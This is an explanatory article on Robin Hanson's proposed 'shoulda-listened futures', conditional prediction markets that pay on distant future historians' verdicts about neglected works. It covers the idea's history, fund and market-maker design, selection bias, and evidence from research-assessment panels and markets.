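# Shoulda-Listened Futures: Robin Hanson's Markets on Whose Work Deserved More Attention

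## What Hanson proposed and where the idea came from

Shoulda-listened futures are a kind of betting market that the economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, proposed in late April 2021. Authors pay a small fee, $20 in Hanson's example, to submit a neglected paper or book. Half of the fee goes into a fund that grows for a century or two and then pays historians to judge a few randomly chosen submissions. The historians state each work's "ideal attention", meaning how much notice it deserved in its own day. The other half supports a market that opens at once, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay according to the historians' eventual verdict. Their price gives the author an immediate estimate of that verdict.

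Hanson described this idea in *Shoulda-Listened Futures*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He added a note to it on 28 April, and *Forecasting Newsletter* (2021) covered the post in its April issue.

### Prediction markets and conditional markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on a later outcome. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a drug passes its trial and nothing if it fails, and it trades at 30 cents. Someone who thinks the drug has a 50% chance expects to make 20 cents per contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks 30 cents is too high sells, which pushes it down. The price settles when no one with money to stake expects to profit from moving it further, so people can use it as a forecast. A price of 30 cents means roughly a 30% chance.

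A conditional market cancels all trades and refunds the money if a stated condition isn't met. Hanson has wanted to run one called "Fire the CEO", according to a discussion of *Forecasting Newsletter*'s look back at 2021. Traders would buy and sell a company's shares in two markets, one conditional on the chief executive resigning by the end of the quarter and the other on him staying. If the shares trade at $52 in the first market and $48 in the second, traders expect the company to be worth $4 a share more if he leaves.

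Shoulda-listened futures are conditional on the historians' lottery picking the work. Hanson suggests that historians might judge only one work in a hundred. An ordinary contract would then trade near zero however good the work was, because it would pay nothing ninety-nine times in a hundred. Refunding trades when the work isn't picked removes the lottery odds from the price, so the price reflects the expected verdict.

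### Thirty years of betting on science

The idea goes back at least to *Could Gambling Save Science*, in which Hanson (1990) argued that universities reward academics for being popular and eloquent when they should reward them for being right. Reviewers risk nothing when they pass judgment, and a researcher who lost his career over an unfashionable idea gains little if the idea is later accepted. Hanson's remedy was "idea futures", a betting market on each disputed question in science, with odds that the press and the public would treat as the current academic consensus. His proposal had a precedent from around 1651, when chemical physicians whom the medical establishment kept from teaching in the British schools offered their rivals a bet of 300 florins. The two sides would divide several hundred sick people by lot, and the bet would be settled by counting the funerals on each side.

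Two of the paper's scenarios matter for what came later. One concerns Alfred Wegener, the German meteorologist who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an intellectual outcast in 1930, some three decades before geologists began to take the theory seriously. With idea futures, Hanson writes, Wegener could have opened a market on his theory, which an official body of geologists would settle in a century, and offered a token bet at odds of 1 to 4, in effect claiming that the theory had at least a 20% chance. His opponents would have had to let the 20% stand or bet enough money to lower it, rather than respond with silence or ridicule. Wegener or his children could have sold the bets at a profit as the evidence came in, although Hanson concedes that this would not have made up for years of neglect.

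In the other scenario, a foundation wants to know the mass of the electron neutrino, a very light particle, and spends millions subsidising bets about it. The market price implies a chance of about 5% that the mass is above a certain threshold. A laboratory spends $300,000 on a three-year measurement and learns that the true chance is at most 0.1%. It quietly bets against the high mass, publishes its result, and sells its bets once the price has fallen to 0.7%, for a gain of $400,000. The foundation gets its answer without having to choose a researcher or a method.

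Hanson returned to the patron's role in 2014, in the Overcoming Bias post *Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets*. The blogger Scott Alexander had just described a utopia where a levy of about 10% on winning bets paid for experiments to test the theories people had bet on. Hanson thought this was backwards because few people want to bet on theories, so a funder should subsidise the bets instead of taxing them. Simply adding money to the pot, as Alexander suggested for questions of special interest, doesn't help either, since anyone who bets can collect a share without having learned anything. Hanson proposed funding a market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell at prices close together. Traders who know something can then always trade, and the subsidy goes to those who move the price towards the truth.

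Hanson preferred bets on abstract claims to bets on particular experiments, because a bet on one experiment mostly subsidises the people who run it. Traders would bet on what the academic consensus will be in a century or two, and bets would be called off if there was none by then. He accepted that some questions would never resolve, because a topic on which scholars still disagree after a century was probably a poor place to spend money on information. He saw demand as the weak point, since only people who mainly want accurate answers would pay for such a market, and "alas such customers seem rare today".

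Agreement on a claim does not settle who deserved attention for it. Hanson had addressed that problem in his Overcoming Bias post *Posterity Review Comes Cheap*, where he pointed out that compound interest makes the labour of future scholars very cheap. The price of one hour of work today, invested at a real return of 5%, would buy about 130 hours in a century and more than 17,000 in two. Later reviewers could read a period's papers and emails, trace where each insight came from and where it led, and find out who had contributed something and who had merely impressed people. People today could then make forecasts about those reviews.

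In 2018, Hanson combined the reviews with the markets in his Overcoming Bias post *How To Fund Prestige Science*. After about 30 years, historians would rank a random selection of papers by the prestige they should have had, and in the meantime traders would bet on the rankings. The scheme also covered people, projects and institutions. It already contained most of the 2021 proposal, including the random selection and the conditional bets, but it still lacked somebody with a reason to pay.

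### The malcontent as customer

Hanson opens the 2021 post by admitting that his usual customers, those who want better information from intellectuals or faster intellectual progress, "seem pretty scarce". He presents the new version as closer to a business plan. For every successful intellectual, he estimates, there are at least hundreds who gave up or carried on in obscurity. Many of them, maybe most, believe the world underrated their work, and he has no doubt that many are right. He calls these people malcontents and proposes to sell to them.

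An author who thinks the market's estimate is too low can bet to raise it. Sceptics would take the other side, and Hanson expects authors to lose a little to them on average, which would attract traders and lower the fees. Once the system held many works, outsiders could also look for patterns, such as which topics, methods, disciplines or genders traders think get too little attention. The patrons of 2014 would have had to pay for this information, but here it is a by-product of a service that disappointed authors buy for their own reasons.

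It is uncertain whether malcontents would pay for this. One reader of the post compared the scheme to a vanity press, which prints a would-be novelist's book for a fee and lets him hope. Another replied that it would be more satisfying to have an official body admit that it had unfairly neglected you. But a vanity press never tells its customers that their books are bad, whereas a malcontent would be paying for a market price that strangers can push down, and most of those who pay will presumably see a low one.

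Another objection in the comments was that posterity may be no fairer than the present. One reader suspected that a loyalist who argued against American independence in the late 1700s would get a less fair hearing now than he got then, because later generations admire the winners of historical battles. The reader also thought it would be hard to convince people who feel undervalued today that the future will treat them better. The reply was that some biases last but most people expect others to fade, so an author has better odds with posterity than with his contemporaries. That expectation is enough to explain why an author would buy, but it does not establish that later judges are fairer or even consistent. Hanson suggests checking this by having present-day historians try the exercise on works from past centuries.

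### Pricing people instead of works

The 2021 post prices works, while Hanson's next version, *Intellectual Prestige Futures* on Overcoming Bias, prices individual academics and is aimed at a different buyer. It cites stock returns for 1871 to 2021, so it probably dates from the end of 2021 or later. By then Hanson had concluded that his earlier plans tried too hard to supply the intellectual progress that academics and their customers say they want. He argues that students, journalists and patrons care more about associating with people who are certified as impressive, so he would give them a better certificate. Each contract would pay according to a historical evaluation of one person made in the distant future, and universities, funders and conference organisers would consult the prices when choosing whom to hire, fund or invite.

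For contracts on individual academics, Hanson would let the payoff rise unevenly with rank, because he thinks the value of their work probably does too. In an invented example, a scholar of middling rank is worth 1, one at the 80th percentile is worth 3, and one at the very top is worth 100. A candidate certain to end up at the 80th percentile would be priced at 3. A riskier candidate, with a 90% chance of being middling and a 10% chance of reaching the top, would be priced at 10.9, although her most likely rank is lower. The market would therefore favour the riskier candidate, even though a hiring committee that wanted to avoid embarrassment would choose the safer one.

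Hanson then partly withdraws this case. He fears that pricing every professor looks "too stark", because it forces academics to admit how much they care about their relative rank. He suggests that historians rate articles and books after all, so that the ratings of a person's works add up to roughly the value of the person. Traders could still deal in contracts on the total, and employers could still use them, but everyone could call that a side issue. He returns to rating works out of tact, and prestige futures are still meant to guide appointments, whereas the 2021 scheme was meant to vindicate authors.

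In the sequel, *More Academic Prestige Futures* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson explains how prices might change academia when decades of known reforms have not. He argues that patrons will not force the change, since they too are mostly buying prestige. But academics defend their prestige as the best available guide to who is preserving, teaching and adding to knowledge, so a visible and more accurate estimate of those contributions would put them in an awkward position. If a department insisted that it knew better than the market whom to hire, Hanson would ask why its members and their admirers were not trading on that knowledge for profit. He expects academics who came to accept the prices as more accurate to adjust their own ratings to match, and jobs, grants and publications to follow.

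The whole argument depends on that acceptance, and the one piece of evidence Hanson offers about it points the other way. He reports that few journals were interested in using prediction markets to learn which of their submissions were likely to replicate, that is, to give the same result when someone repeats the study. Editors who can ignore a forecast that a new experiment could test will find it even easier to ignore one about the opinions of future historians. A reader had the opposite worry, that the prices would matter too much and scientists would learn which features of a paper raise its price and manipulate their data to produce them. The reply in the comments was that scientists already do this for journals, so the markets need only avoid making it worse.

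The Foresight Institute, where Hanson was a visiting researcher when he wrote the 1990 paper, has published a talk summary that includes a budget for the programme. In *Reforming Academic Incentives*, Hanson estimates that the expert analysis may need six professors for six years, costing $5 million. Another $100 million would go to ten people picked by the markets. The summary describes the plan as "more worth trying than known to work". The early tests of success are whether anyone trades and whether the professors can find a way to rate past progress. The later tests are whether the market is still running and whether its prices influence academia.

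### The kinship with futarchy

Hanson is better known for futarchy, a form of government he proposed in 2000 under the slogan "vote on values, bet on beliefs". Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare. For each proposed policy, traders bet on the future value of that measure in two conditional markets. Bets in the first count only if the government adopts the policy, and bets in the second only if it does not. If the price in the first market is clearly higher, the policy becomes law.

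Shoulda-listened futures have the same structure as futarchy. Somebody sets a standard of success in advance, somebody else applies it much later, and traders forecast the result in between. Under futarchy the market price determines the decision, whereas a shoulda-listened price, high or low, doesn't oblige anyone to read a neglected book or do anything else. Prestige futures fall between the two, since Hanson's 2018 version included bets on how a paper would rank if a given journal published it, and he imagined journals using those bets to choose what to publish.

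The more modest scheme also has an advantage in the conditions it sets. A government may adopt a policy because the economy is already doing well, and a price that counts only if the policy is adopted will then reflect the state of the economy as well as the policy's effect. The lottery avoids this problem because it picks works at random, regardless of their qualities.

Nobody appears to have built shoulda-listened futures or either form of prestige futures, although Hanson has experience building other prediction markets. His university biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, credits him as a principal architect of an internal market at the software company Xanadu in 1990, of the Foresight Exchange on the web from 1994, and of several markets that American defence and intelligence research agencies funded between 2001 and 2015. None of these markets pays according to how historians in the distant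 future judge the work.

The most similar project to have run is probably Replication Markets, in which people bet on whether published findings would replicate. *Forecasting Newsletter* reported in November 2021 that it was paying out $142,000 on 121 resolved questions. One of its most successful traders started with a statistical model of which studies replicate, but dropped it after finding that he could make more money by predicting how other traders would move the price. He could choose between betting on the results and betting on price movements, but a market that settles after a century is unlikely to pay anyone now alive, so traders who want to profit in their lifetimes have to sell to someone else.

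## How to set up the fund, the question and the market

### The fund

The fund invests half of each author's $20 for a century. At 3% a year above inflation, that $10 grows to about $192. This would not pay a historian for long, so Hanson pools the money and has historians judge only one work in a hundred, which leaves about $19,000 for each judged work.

This sum would be about $339,000 at a 6% rate of return, but only about $2,700 at 1%. Hanson's 2021 post on Overcoming Bias uses 3% and 6%. His later post on prestige futures uses 7%, the average return on large American companies' shares since 1871. He thinks a fund could earn that much if "the taxman stays aside".

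Small yearly losses add up over a century. A management fee of one percentage point a year would cut the $19,000 to about $7,200, and a tax of a quarter of each year's return would cut it to about $9,300. If the institution that holds the money has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has only a 37% chance of lasting the hundred years. The figures also treat historians' pay as constant. If it rises by 1.5% a year in real terms, $19,000 will buy only as much of a historian's time as $4,300 does now, or about two weeks at $50 an hour. Hanson expects better tools and more knowledge to help historians get more done in that time.

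An organiser whose budget is too small can judge fewer works. Hanson described a similar device in 1990, which he called an audit lottery. If a market held only $10 and the judge cost more than traders were willing to give up, the organiser would gamble the whole pot. A win would provide enough to pay the judge, and a loss would make every bet worthless. The 2021 version is better for traders because it refunds their bets on any work that isn't drawn.

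### The question for the historians

Historians paid by the fund have a reason to flatter the people who paid into it. Hanson worries that they would give every work an A+, so he has them divide a fixed total of attention among the works. The organiser picks a measure of attention that anyone can calculate when an author submits a work, based on things like citations, where the work appeared and whether a dissertation passed. The organiser adds up the attention that all the works received to get the total, and the historians can give one work more only by giving others less.

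Suppose a set contains five works, and each contract pays one cent for every percentage point of ideal attention.

| Work | Attention it received | Ideal attention | Contract pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 30 cents |
| B | 25% | 20% | 20 cents |
| C | 10% | 10% | 10 cents |
| D | 4% | 5% | 5 cents |
| E | 1% | 35% | 35 cents |

If work E trades at 12 cents today, traders expect the historians to assign it 12% of the attention, twelve times what it got. Anyone who buys at 12 and holds the contract until this verdict makes 23 cents. But the price is an average, so it could mean that everyone expects a verdict of about 12%, or that traders see one chance in three of 34% and otherwise expect 1%. An author would probably like to know which, and the organiser could add contracts on particular ranges to show this.

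Work E can gain so much only because work A is in the set. But Hanson's customers are neglected authors, and someone whose work is already famous has little reason to pay $20 to risk losing attention. If every work in a set had been ignored, the historians could rank them against one another but could not conclude that the world had neglected them all. So the organiser would have to enter some well-known works and pay for judging them.

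The organiser should also announce the sets before trading starts, since a work that deserves 35% beside these four might deserve 2% beside *On the Origin of Species*. Hanson suggests drawing related works together because it makes the historians' task easier. If the organiser groups works by field and year in advance, traders will also know which works each one will be compared with.

The historians also need an objective, and Hanson proposes intellectual progress. By that standard, a work deserved more attention if the attention would probably have helped the world appreciate valuable truths sooner. Even a mistaken paper might qualify if it would have led someone to the right experiment. More readers for a correct paper would have changed almost nothing if a better-known rival published the same result a month later.

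Hanson would let the historians judge which truths are valuable by the values of their own time, which he thinks is easier than asking them to judge by ours. An author is therefore betting on future tastes as well as on her own merit. A paper that solved an urgent problem of 2021 could score badly if nobody in 2121 cares about that problem.

### The market maker and the hopeful author

The other $10 pays for a market maker. Hanson's post doesn't specify one, but an obvious candidate is the rule in his 2007 paper, *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. A trader who moves the probability of an outcome from *p* to *q* gains *b* ln(*q*/*p*) if that outcome happens, where the organiser chooses *b*. A trader who lowered that probability loses money. When traders move the price one after another, their combined gain depends only on the opening and closing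 prices, so the subsidy pays for the overall improvement however many people trade. If the market opens with *n* equally likely outcomes, the organiser can lose at most *b* ln *n*.

With two outcomes and a $10 subsidy, *b* is about 14.4. A trader who raises the price from 50% to 80% pays about $13 for 20 contracts that pay $1 each if he is right. He makes nearly $7 if he is right and loses the $13 if he is wrong.

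A neglected work would open well below 50%, though. Suppose work E opens at 1%, the share of attention it received. The organiser would then lose most if the historians gave it everything, and to keep that loss to $10 he would have to set *b* at about 2.2. In such a thin market, E's author could raise its price from 1 to 12 cents by spending 26 cents.

Many authors would surely do so, and Hanson is counting on their losses to sceptics to keep fees down. People who trade out of pride are useful to a market because well-informed traders have no one to profit from if they can trade only with each other.

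However, sceptics would have to tie up far more money than they stand to make. To push work E back from 12 cents to 1, a sceptic buys contracts that pay for all the attention it does *not* receive, starting at 88 cents each. He has to put up $5.40, and if the historians agree with him, he makes 20 cents a century later. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes the same asymmetry in ordinary markets, following an analysis by the economist Werner Antweiler. At a price of 20 cents, a bet in favour ties up 20 cents and a bet against ties up 80, so a long wait deters sceptics more and low prices drift upwards. Most malcontents' works would have low prices, so the market would overrate the work of its own customers.

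The fixed total helps here, in a way Hanson doesn't mention. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes how the betting platform Polymarket handles questions where exactly one of several outcomes can happen. A trader who bets against several of the outcomes can lose at most one of those bets, so the platform lets him convert part of his position into something close to cash. Bets against several works' shares of ideal attention can also guarantee a minimum payout, because the shares in a set always add up to 100%. Suppose ten works in a large set trade at 3 cents each and deserve 1 cent. A sceptic who buys one contract against each pays $9.70 but is certain to get at least $9 back, so the exchange could release that $9 at once. He then ties up 70 cents to make 20 cents, a return of 29% instead of 2%. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts in Polymarket's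 linked markets trade closer to their full value than those in ordinary markets, especially when many outcomes are linked.

### Waiting a century to be paid

Even a return of 29% is poor if it takes a hundred years. A trader who turns $1 into $2 over a century has earned 0.7% a year, while a fund earning 3% a year would have turned the same dollar into $19. A sensible trader would not hold such a bet unless the stake earned a return in the meantime.

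Gebele and Matthes measured what happens when stakes earn little or nothing. For months in 2025, traders on Polymarket could pay about 96 cents for a contract that would pay $1 if Jesus Christ did not return that year. Few of them can have thought he had a 4% chance of returning. The contract was cheap because buying it meant locking up money for most of the year. Near-certain contracts on the platform generally look more underpriced the longer they have to run, and correcting prices for the delay removed 48% to 88% of this pattern. Their estimates imply that traders want an average of about 3% to 7% a year for locked-up money. At those rates, a contract certain to pay $1 in a century would sell today for between 5 cents and about a tenth of a cent. Nobody could then read a price of 12 cents on work E as a forecast.

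Hanson had dealt with this in 1990 by letting people bet assets instead of cash. A bank takes a share in an investment fund and splits it into two claims, one for each side of the question. Whoever holds the winning claim gets the share and all its growth. He suggested a fund that holds a bit of everything, so that worries about the fund would not matter more to bettors than the question. Someone who doubles his shares over the century earns the fund's return plus 0.7% a year.

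The large platforms have since adopted a simpler version. Kalshi has offered 3.50% a year on open positions, and Polymarket 4% in selected markets. Maresca tested the idea in simulated markets where ten AI agents traded on an event either four days or two years away. Without interest, the longer wait added an average of 0.72 percentage points of error, much less than the 6 points that theory predicted. Paying interest removed about 83% of that added error and raised the share of wealth the agents put into the two-year market from 17% to 62%. These results are encouraging, but a century is fifty times as long as the longest wait he tested, and AI agents may be more patient than people.

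Interest makes the wait bearable but not profitable, so most traders would need to sell before the verdict. Hanson points out that fifty-year-olds buy forty-year bonds without counting on living to ninety, because they can sell whenever they like. But a bond pays interest along the way and is easy to value. Hanson concedes that little new information arrives each year in a very long market, so there is less to gain from being well informed. A stubborn trader could also push the price the wrong way and hold it there until other traders gave up and sold at a loss. The organiser could shorten the wait by adding markets on nearer events, such as how often other papers will cite a work by 2040, and letting people trade on the link between those events and the verdict.

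### Why the draw has to be random

Hanson introduced the lottery to save money, but it also protects the price from a well-known flaw in conditional markets. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger Dynomight illustrates the flaw using the example of people Scott Alexander had banned from commenting on his blog. Each could write an appeal, and traders would bet on whether Alexander would reinstate the person if he read it. Suppose an assistant forwards only the appeals priced at 80% or higher. Bets on hopeless appeals never count, so traders can safely bid every price up to about 80%. The problem goes away if Alexander reads appeals at random.

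Historians who chose which works to judge would, like the assistant, presumably pick ones that someone had rediscovered in the meantime. Bets on a forgotten paper would then count only if it had turned out to matter, so its price would be high even if it was very unlikely to matter. With a random draw, bets on the paper are just as likely to count if it stays forgotten.

This is harder for futarchy, because there the price decides what happens. Hanson discusses an example of Dynomight's that someone later ran as a real market. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. People bet on whether each coin will land heads. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price at the close and refunds bets on the other. A day before the close, everyone learns what coin B is. If it is the tails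 coin, its price collapses, the organiser flips coin A, and the people who bet on B get their money back. Because they can hardly lose, they bid B's price far above A's, although A was the better choice before the news came out.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that such prices are badly wrong, but replies that this happens only when traders learn something new after setting a price and before somebody decides. An organiser can avoid the problem by announcing the time of the decision just beforehand and letting people with inside knowledge trade. An organiser who doesn't know when he will want to decide can open a new market before each possible decision time, with waiting as one of the options.

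Hanson also agrees that random decisions would solve the problem, but in *Decision Selection Bias* he says they seem expensive. He suggests that a futarchy could randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise adopt. A reader asked whether this would help unless the bets counted only in the random cases. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) cites a 2011 theorem by Chen and colleagues that underlies this concern. Under the theorem, a market whose prices guide a decision strictly rewards honest forecasts only if the decision is random and every option has some chance of being chosen. The decision-maker must therefore sometimes choose an option forecast to be worse, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out.

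That could lead a government to adopt a harmful policy, but with shoulda-listened futures it only means that historians sometimes spend $19,000 on a paper everyone expected to be worthless.

Even with a random draw, the price can influence the verdict in other ways. If a high price brings a paper new readers who build on it, the historians may be more impressed by it. Hanson would let authors pay more for a better chance of having their work judged. This is harmless if they choose the amount when they submit. But if they could add money later, they would do so once their work was winning recognition, and the draw would again favour works that had done well.

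Random selection also allows a larger subsidy for each market. Suppose the organiser forms a hundred sets and will draw exactly one. Bets on the other ninety-nine will be refunded, so the same money can back all hundred. Each market could then have $1,000 behind it instead of $10, and raising work E from 1 to 12 cents would cost its author $26 instead of 26 cents. Traders could reuse their own money too. Commenters on *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a post defending such markets, raised doubts. A trader who spends an afternoon reading a paper has only a small chance of being paid for it, and he takes on much more risk even if the prize is large enough to make up for this on average. Someone who wants to distort a price will usually get his money back.

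### The problem with Hanson's added note

In the note he added on 28 April, Hanson drops the fixed 1% chance. He would invest the fees in riskier assets, which earn more on average, and fix the amount that historians spend on each work. A work's chance of being judged would then depend on how well the investments did. If an evaluation costs $20,000, a $10 fee buys a chance of about 1% at a 3% return and about 17% at a 6% return. Hanson acknowledges that more evaluations would happen in worlds where investments do well, but he thinks customers won't mind, since they already accept that historians will probably never judge their work.

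The more serious problem is that this distorts the price. If both rates of return are equally likely, about 95% of the cases in which bets count are in the richer world, so the price reflects almost entirely the verdict there. Suppose historians would give a book that predicts rapid growth 40% of the attention in the richer world and 10% in the poorer one. Its average is 25%, but it would trade at about 38 cents. A book that predicts stagnation, with the two verdicts reversed, would have the same average but trade at about 12 cents. The draw is still random within each world, but a work's chance of being drawn now depends on how rich the world is, which also affects the verdict. The same kind of bias would arise if the historians chose the works themselves.

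The simplest remedy is to return to a fixed 1% and let the budget vary, so that historians spend $19,000 per work in the poorer world and $339,000 in the richer one. Alternatively, the organiser could use Dynomight's idea of making bets larger where they are less likely to count, which here means about eighteen times larger in the poorer world. Traders would then have to set aside far more money to cover their bets.

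Even with a fixed chance, the stakes could bring back some of the distortion. If traders bet shares in a fund, the shares they win are worth about eighteen times as much in the richer world, so they may care more about being right there. Hanson wrote in 1990 that the choice of asset shouldn't affect the price unless the asset's performance is correlated with the claim. The two would be correlated for books about growth and stagnation.

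## Testing whether later judges agree and whether markets can predict them

A price on a neglected work is useful only if different teams of historians would reach similar verdicts, those verdicts are roughly right, and traders can predict them. British and Italian research assessments offer some evidence on how much experts agree, and traders in several small markets have tried to forecast expert verdicts. It is much harder to test whether later judges are right.

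### Hanson's pilot and what expert panels show

In his 2021 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests giving today's historians the same task for papers that are one or two centuries old. Several teams would independently reallocate the attention among the same papers. The organiser would check how closely their answers match and whether this varies by subject. New teams could repeat the exercise a decade or two later to show how much the verdicts change. Hanson also hopes to learn how broad a set of works should be and whether specialists or generalists should judge it. Consistent verdicts would help him sell the scheme, because an author has more reason to pay if the verdict doesn't depend on who gives it.

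Nobody appears to have run this pilot, although the first round needs no fund, no market and no long wait.

Whoever does run it should be careful about what they compare. Suppose two teams judge the five works from the earlier example.

| Work | Attention it received | Team 1's verdict | Team 2's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| B | 25% | 22% | 25% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| D | 4% | 4% | 14% |
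| E | 1% | 9% | 1% |

The two verdicts have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, but the teams disagree about which work the world neglected, which is all a malcontent cares about. Team 1 thinks it was work E, and team 2 thinks it was work D. The changes each team made have a correlation of only 0.36, and all of that comes from both teams taking attention away from work A. Judges who mostly defer to existing reputations will always seem to agree, so the pilot should measure agreement about the changes.

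The best evidence on expert agreement comes from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which panels of British academics grade universities' research, with four stars as the top grade. Universities sometimes submit the same article to panels in different subjects. *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?* (2022) found that such panels gave an article the same grade 58.9% of the time. The study estimates that the figure would be about 53% for articles submitted only once. It excluded cases where one panel had graded an article twice, since panel members may have noticed the duplicate and copied the score.

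An agreement rate of 53% is low for a scale with so few grades. If two panels each gave three stars to a random half of the articles and four stars to the rest, they would agree 50% of the time by chance. Real panels don't grade this way, and panels in different subjects can legitimately apply different standards. Historians would have far more time for each work and would know what came of it. Still, experts in neighbouring fields often disagreed about recent papers.

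Italian data suggest that a second expert's review may add little information beyond a citation count. *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level* (2020) found that metrics generally agreed with reviewers about as well as two reviewers agreed with each other. Metrics and reviewers also tended to agree more about whole institutions than about single publications, presumably because errors average out, but neither result helps the author of one uncited paper.

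Random disagreement wouldn't ruin the price, because traders are forecasting the average verdict, but it would limit how well the price could predict any particular verdict. If two teams' verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, even prices that exactly matched historians' average verdicts would have a correlation of only about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with the verdicts of a single team. A trader who has studied a paper carefully can then easily lose to someone who guessed. Averaging the verdicts of four teams would raise the maximum correlation to about 0.89, but each team would have less than $5,000 of the $19,000 to spend.

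### Whether agreement means the judges are right

Teams can also agree because they share a mistake. Retrodiction is a better test for some historical judgements. It means stating what happened before seeing the evidence that would settle it. In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) point out that historians do this all the time without admitting it. One historian concluded that Churchill's friendship with Roosevelt had effectively ended the issue of Britain's First World War debts in 1940. Archives later showed that the debts caused diplomatic friction for decades.

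Gill and colleagues want historians to make such guesses publicly and state how confident they are. Britain's National Archives withholds many government files for twenty years, so a historian could publish a prediction of what a file contains and check it when the file is released. They also propose tournaments in which organisers who have seen newly released documents describe the context to historians and score their guesses about the contents. These would be modelled on forecasting tournaments from the 1980s and 1990s that collected nearly 30,000 predictions from experts. In those tournaments, experts who explained everything with one big idea did no better than chance, while those who drew on many ideas did modestly better. Nobody knows yet whether the same is true of guesses about the past.

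Retrodiction can't test a verdict about ideal attention, though. The claim that a paper deserved 9% of the attention instead of 1% is about what would have happened if more people had read it, and no archive records that. Gill and colleagues also distinguish predicting the factual past from reasoning about hypothetical pasts. Agreement between judges is the only test available for the verdict itself.

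The facts behind a verdict can turn out to be wrong. Suppose a historian says that a paper from 1920 deserved far more readers because the laboratory that made the discovery in 1950 had never heard of the paper. If the laboratory's letters later show that its director had read the paper and dismissed it, the argument loses much of its support. An organiser could therefore hire historians who had done well in retrodiction tournaments. They would be good at the factual part of the job, though perhaps no better than anyone else at the hypothetical part.

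The most worrying shared mistake is a preference for history's winners. The reader who brought up the American loyalists under Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias also pointed to Hanson's own argument for challenge trials of Covid vaccines, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. The reader expected future historians to reject the idea, both because they would feel the same discomfort that led officials to dismiss it and because saying that the world should have run the trials would be an attack on people whom history had come to admire. Some biases fade, but later judges could still undervalue work that runs into one that lasts.

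The organiser of Hanson's pilot could look for this bias by choosing teams with different loyalties. For example, British and American historians could judge the same pamphlets from the 1770s. If both gave the loyalists a similar share, the reader's suspicion would look weaker. If they didn't, nobody would know which team was right, but authors would learn that the verdict depends on who the judges are. They would learn much less from agreement among five American teams.

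Hindsight bias, the tendency to think that one would have seen an outcome coming, is harder to remove by choosing different judges. Gill and colleagues cite an article by Aroop Mukharji and Richard Zeckhauser, who think that everyone, including professional historians, underplays past uncertainty to some degree. The bias matters less for works that were right by luck, because Hanson's standard is intellectual progress, and attention to a lucky guess could have led people to the truth as soon as attention to a careful argument. It mainly distorts historians' estimates of how much difference the attention would have made. Someone who knows that a theory won will tend to exaggerate how easily a few more readers in 1850 could have proved it. The usual remedy is to write down a prediction before seeing the evidence, but historians who judge a famous dispute already know how it ended.

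Values also drift, and Hanson accepts this when he lets historians judge by the values of their own time. Repeating the pilot would show how fast they drift, provided the organiser separates drift from ordinary disagreement. Suppose the correlation between teams is 0.6 when they work in the same year and 0.54 when they work twenty years apart. Drift would then have reduced the correlation by a tenth. If it kept doing so every twenty years, teams working a century apart would have a correlation of about 0.35. But values may change in jumps, which two rounds twenty years apart could miss.

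### Markets that forecast expert verdicts

The most informative market for Hanson's purposes is one on the 2014 REF. For *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations* (2015), Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues invited researchers and doctoral students from all of Britain's chemistry departments to bet on the scores of 33 departments. Only sixteen people took part. Each first guessed every department's score in a survey, then received points worth £30 to bet with over two weeks. They bet on which of eight ranges a department's average grade would fall into, and a market maker set the prices using the logarithmic rule described earlier. The official results came out shortly after the market closed.

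| Forecast | Correlation with actual scores | Correlation with actual ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Average survey answer | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Survey answers weighted by self-rated knowledge | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Scores from the previous assessment, in 2008 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The market predicted well, but so did a survey of the same people and the assumption that nothing had changed since 2008. The market's forecasts were closer to the actual scores than the survey's, though Munafo and colleagues partly attribute this to luck in the opening prices. The market maker started every department at an average grade of 2.75, which happened to be about right for the weaker ones. Few people traded on those departments, so their prices hardly moved.

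The market's main failure was Liverpool, which it ranked fifteenth with a predicted grade of 2.85. Liverpool came second with 3.50, just behind Cambridge. Shoulda-listened futures are supposed to catch surprises like this, but the price was so close to its starting point that traders had barely expressed an opinion. Half the departments had four traders or fewer, and two had none. The departments that later scored best attracted the most traders, perhaps because they were already well known. An obscure paper would presumably attract even fewer traders.

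Universities' choices about whom to submit may also explain some of the surprises. They could leave out weaker researchers, and departments that left more people out tended to do better than expected from the survey. A trader who wanted to predict the results had to predict these choices as well as the quality of the research.

Munafo and colleagues suggest a version of Hanson's lottery for future assessments, in which the government would fully assess a random selection of departments and use market prices to estimate the rest. They doubt that universities would accept money based on a predicted score, and they don't recommend replacing the assessment with a market. They also tried to run a market on philosophy departments but could not recruit anyone to trade in it. That may be the most discouraging result in the paper, since so many works by neglected intellectuals are presumably closer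 to philosophy than to chemistry.

Predicting grades for single works is harder than predicting departmental averages. The University of Bristol and Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, tested such predictions in six markets at three universities. Thomson's *Can prediction markets be used to help assess research quality?* reports that between 4 and 31 academics in each market bet on the grades of their own department's work. The markets covered 170 outputs in psychology, biology, chemistry, and life and environmental sciences. The actual grades for single outputs were not available, so the researchers compared the prices with the verdicts of mock panels the departments had set up to prepare for the REF. The correlation was 0.48, and markets with more traders and more trades tended to match the panels more closely.

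That result is respectable, given how often real panels disagree. But the mock panels were trying to guess what the real panels would say, so the traders were predicting other people's forecasts. The panels and the traders also came from the same departments, and may have shared opinions of their colleagues.

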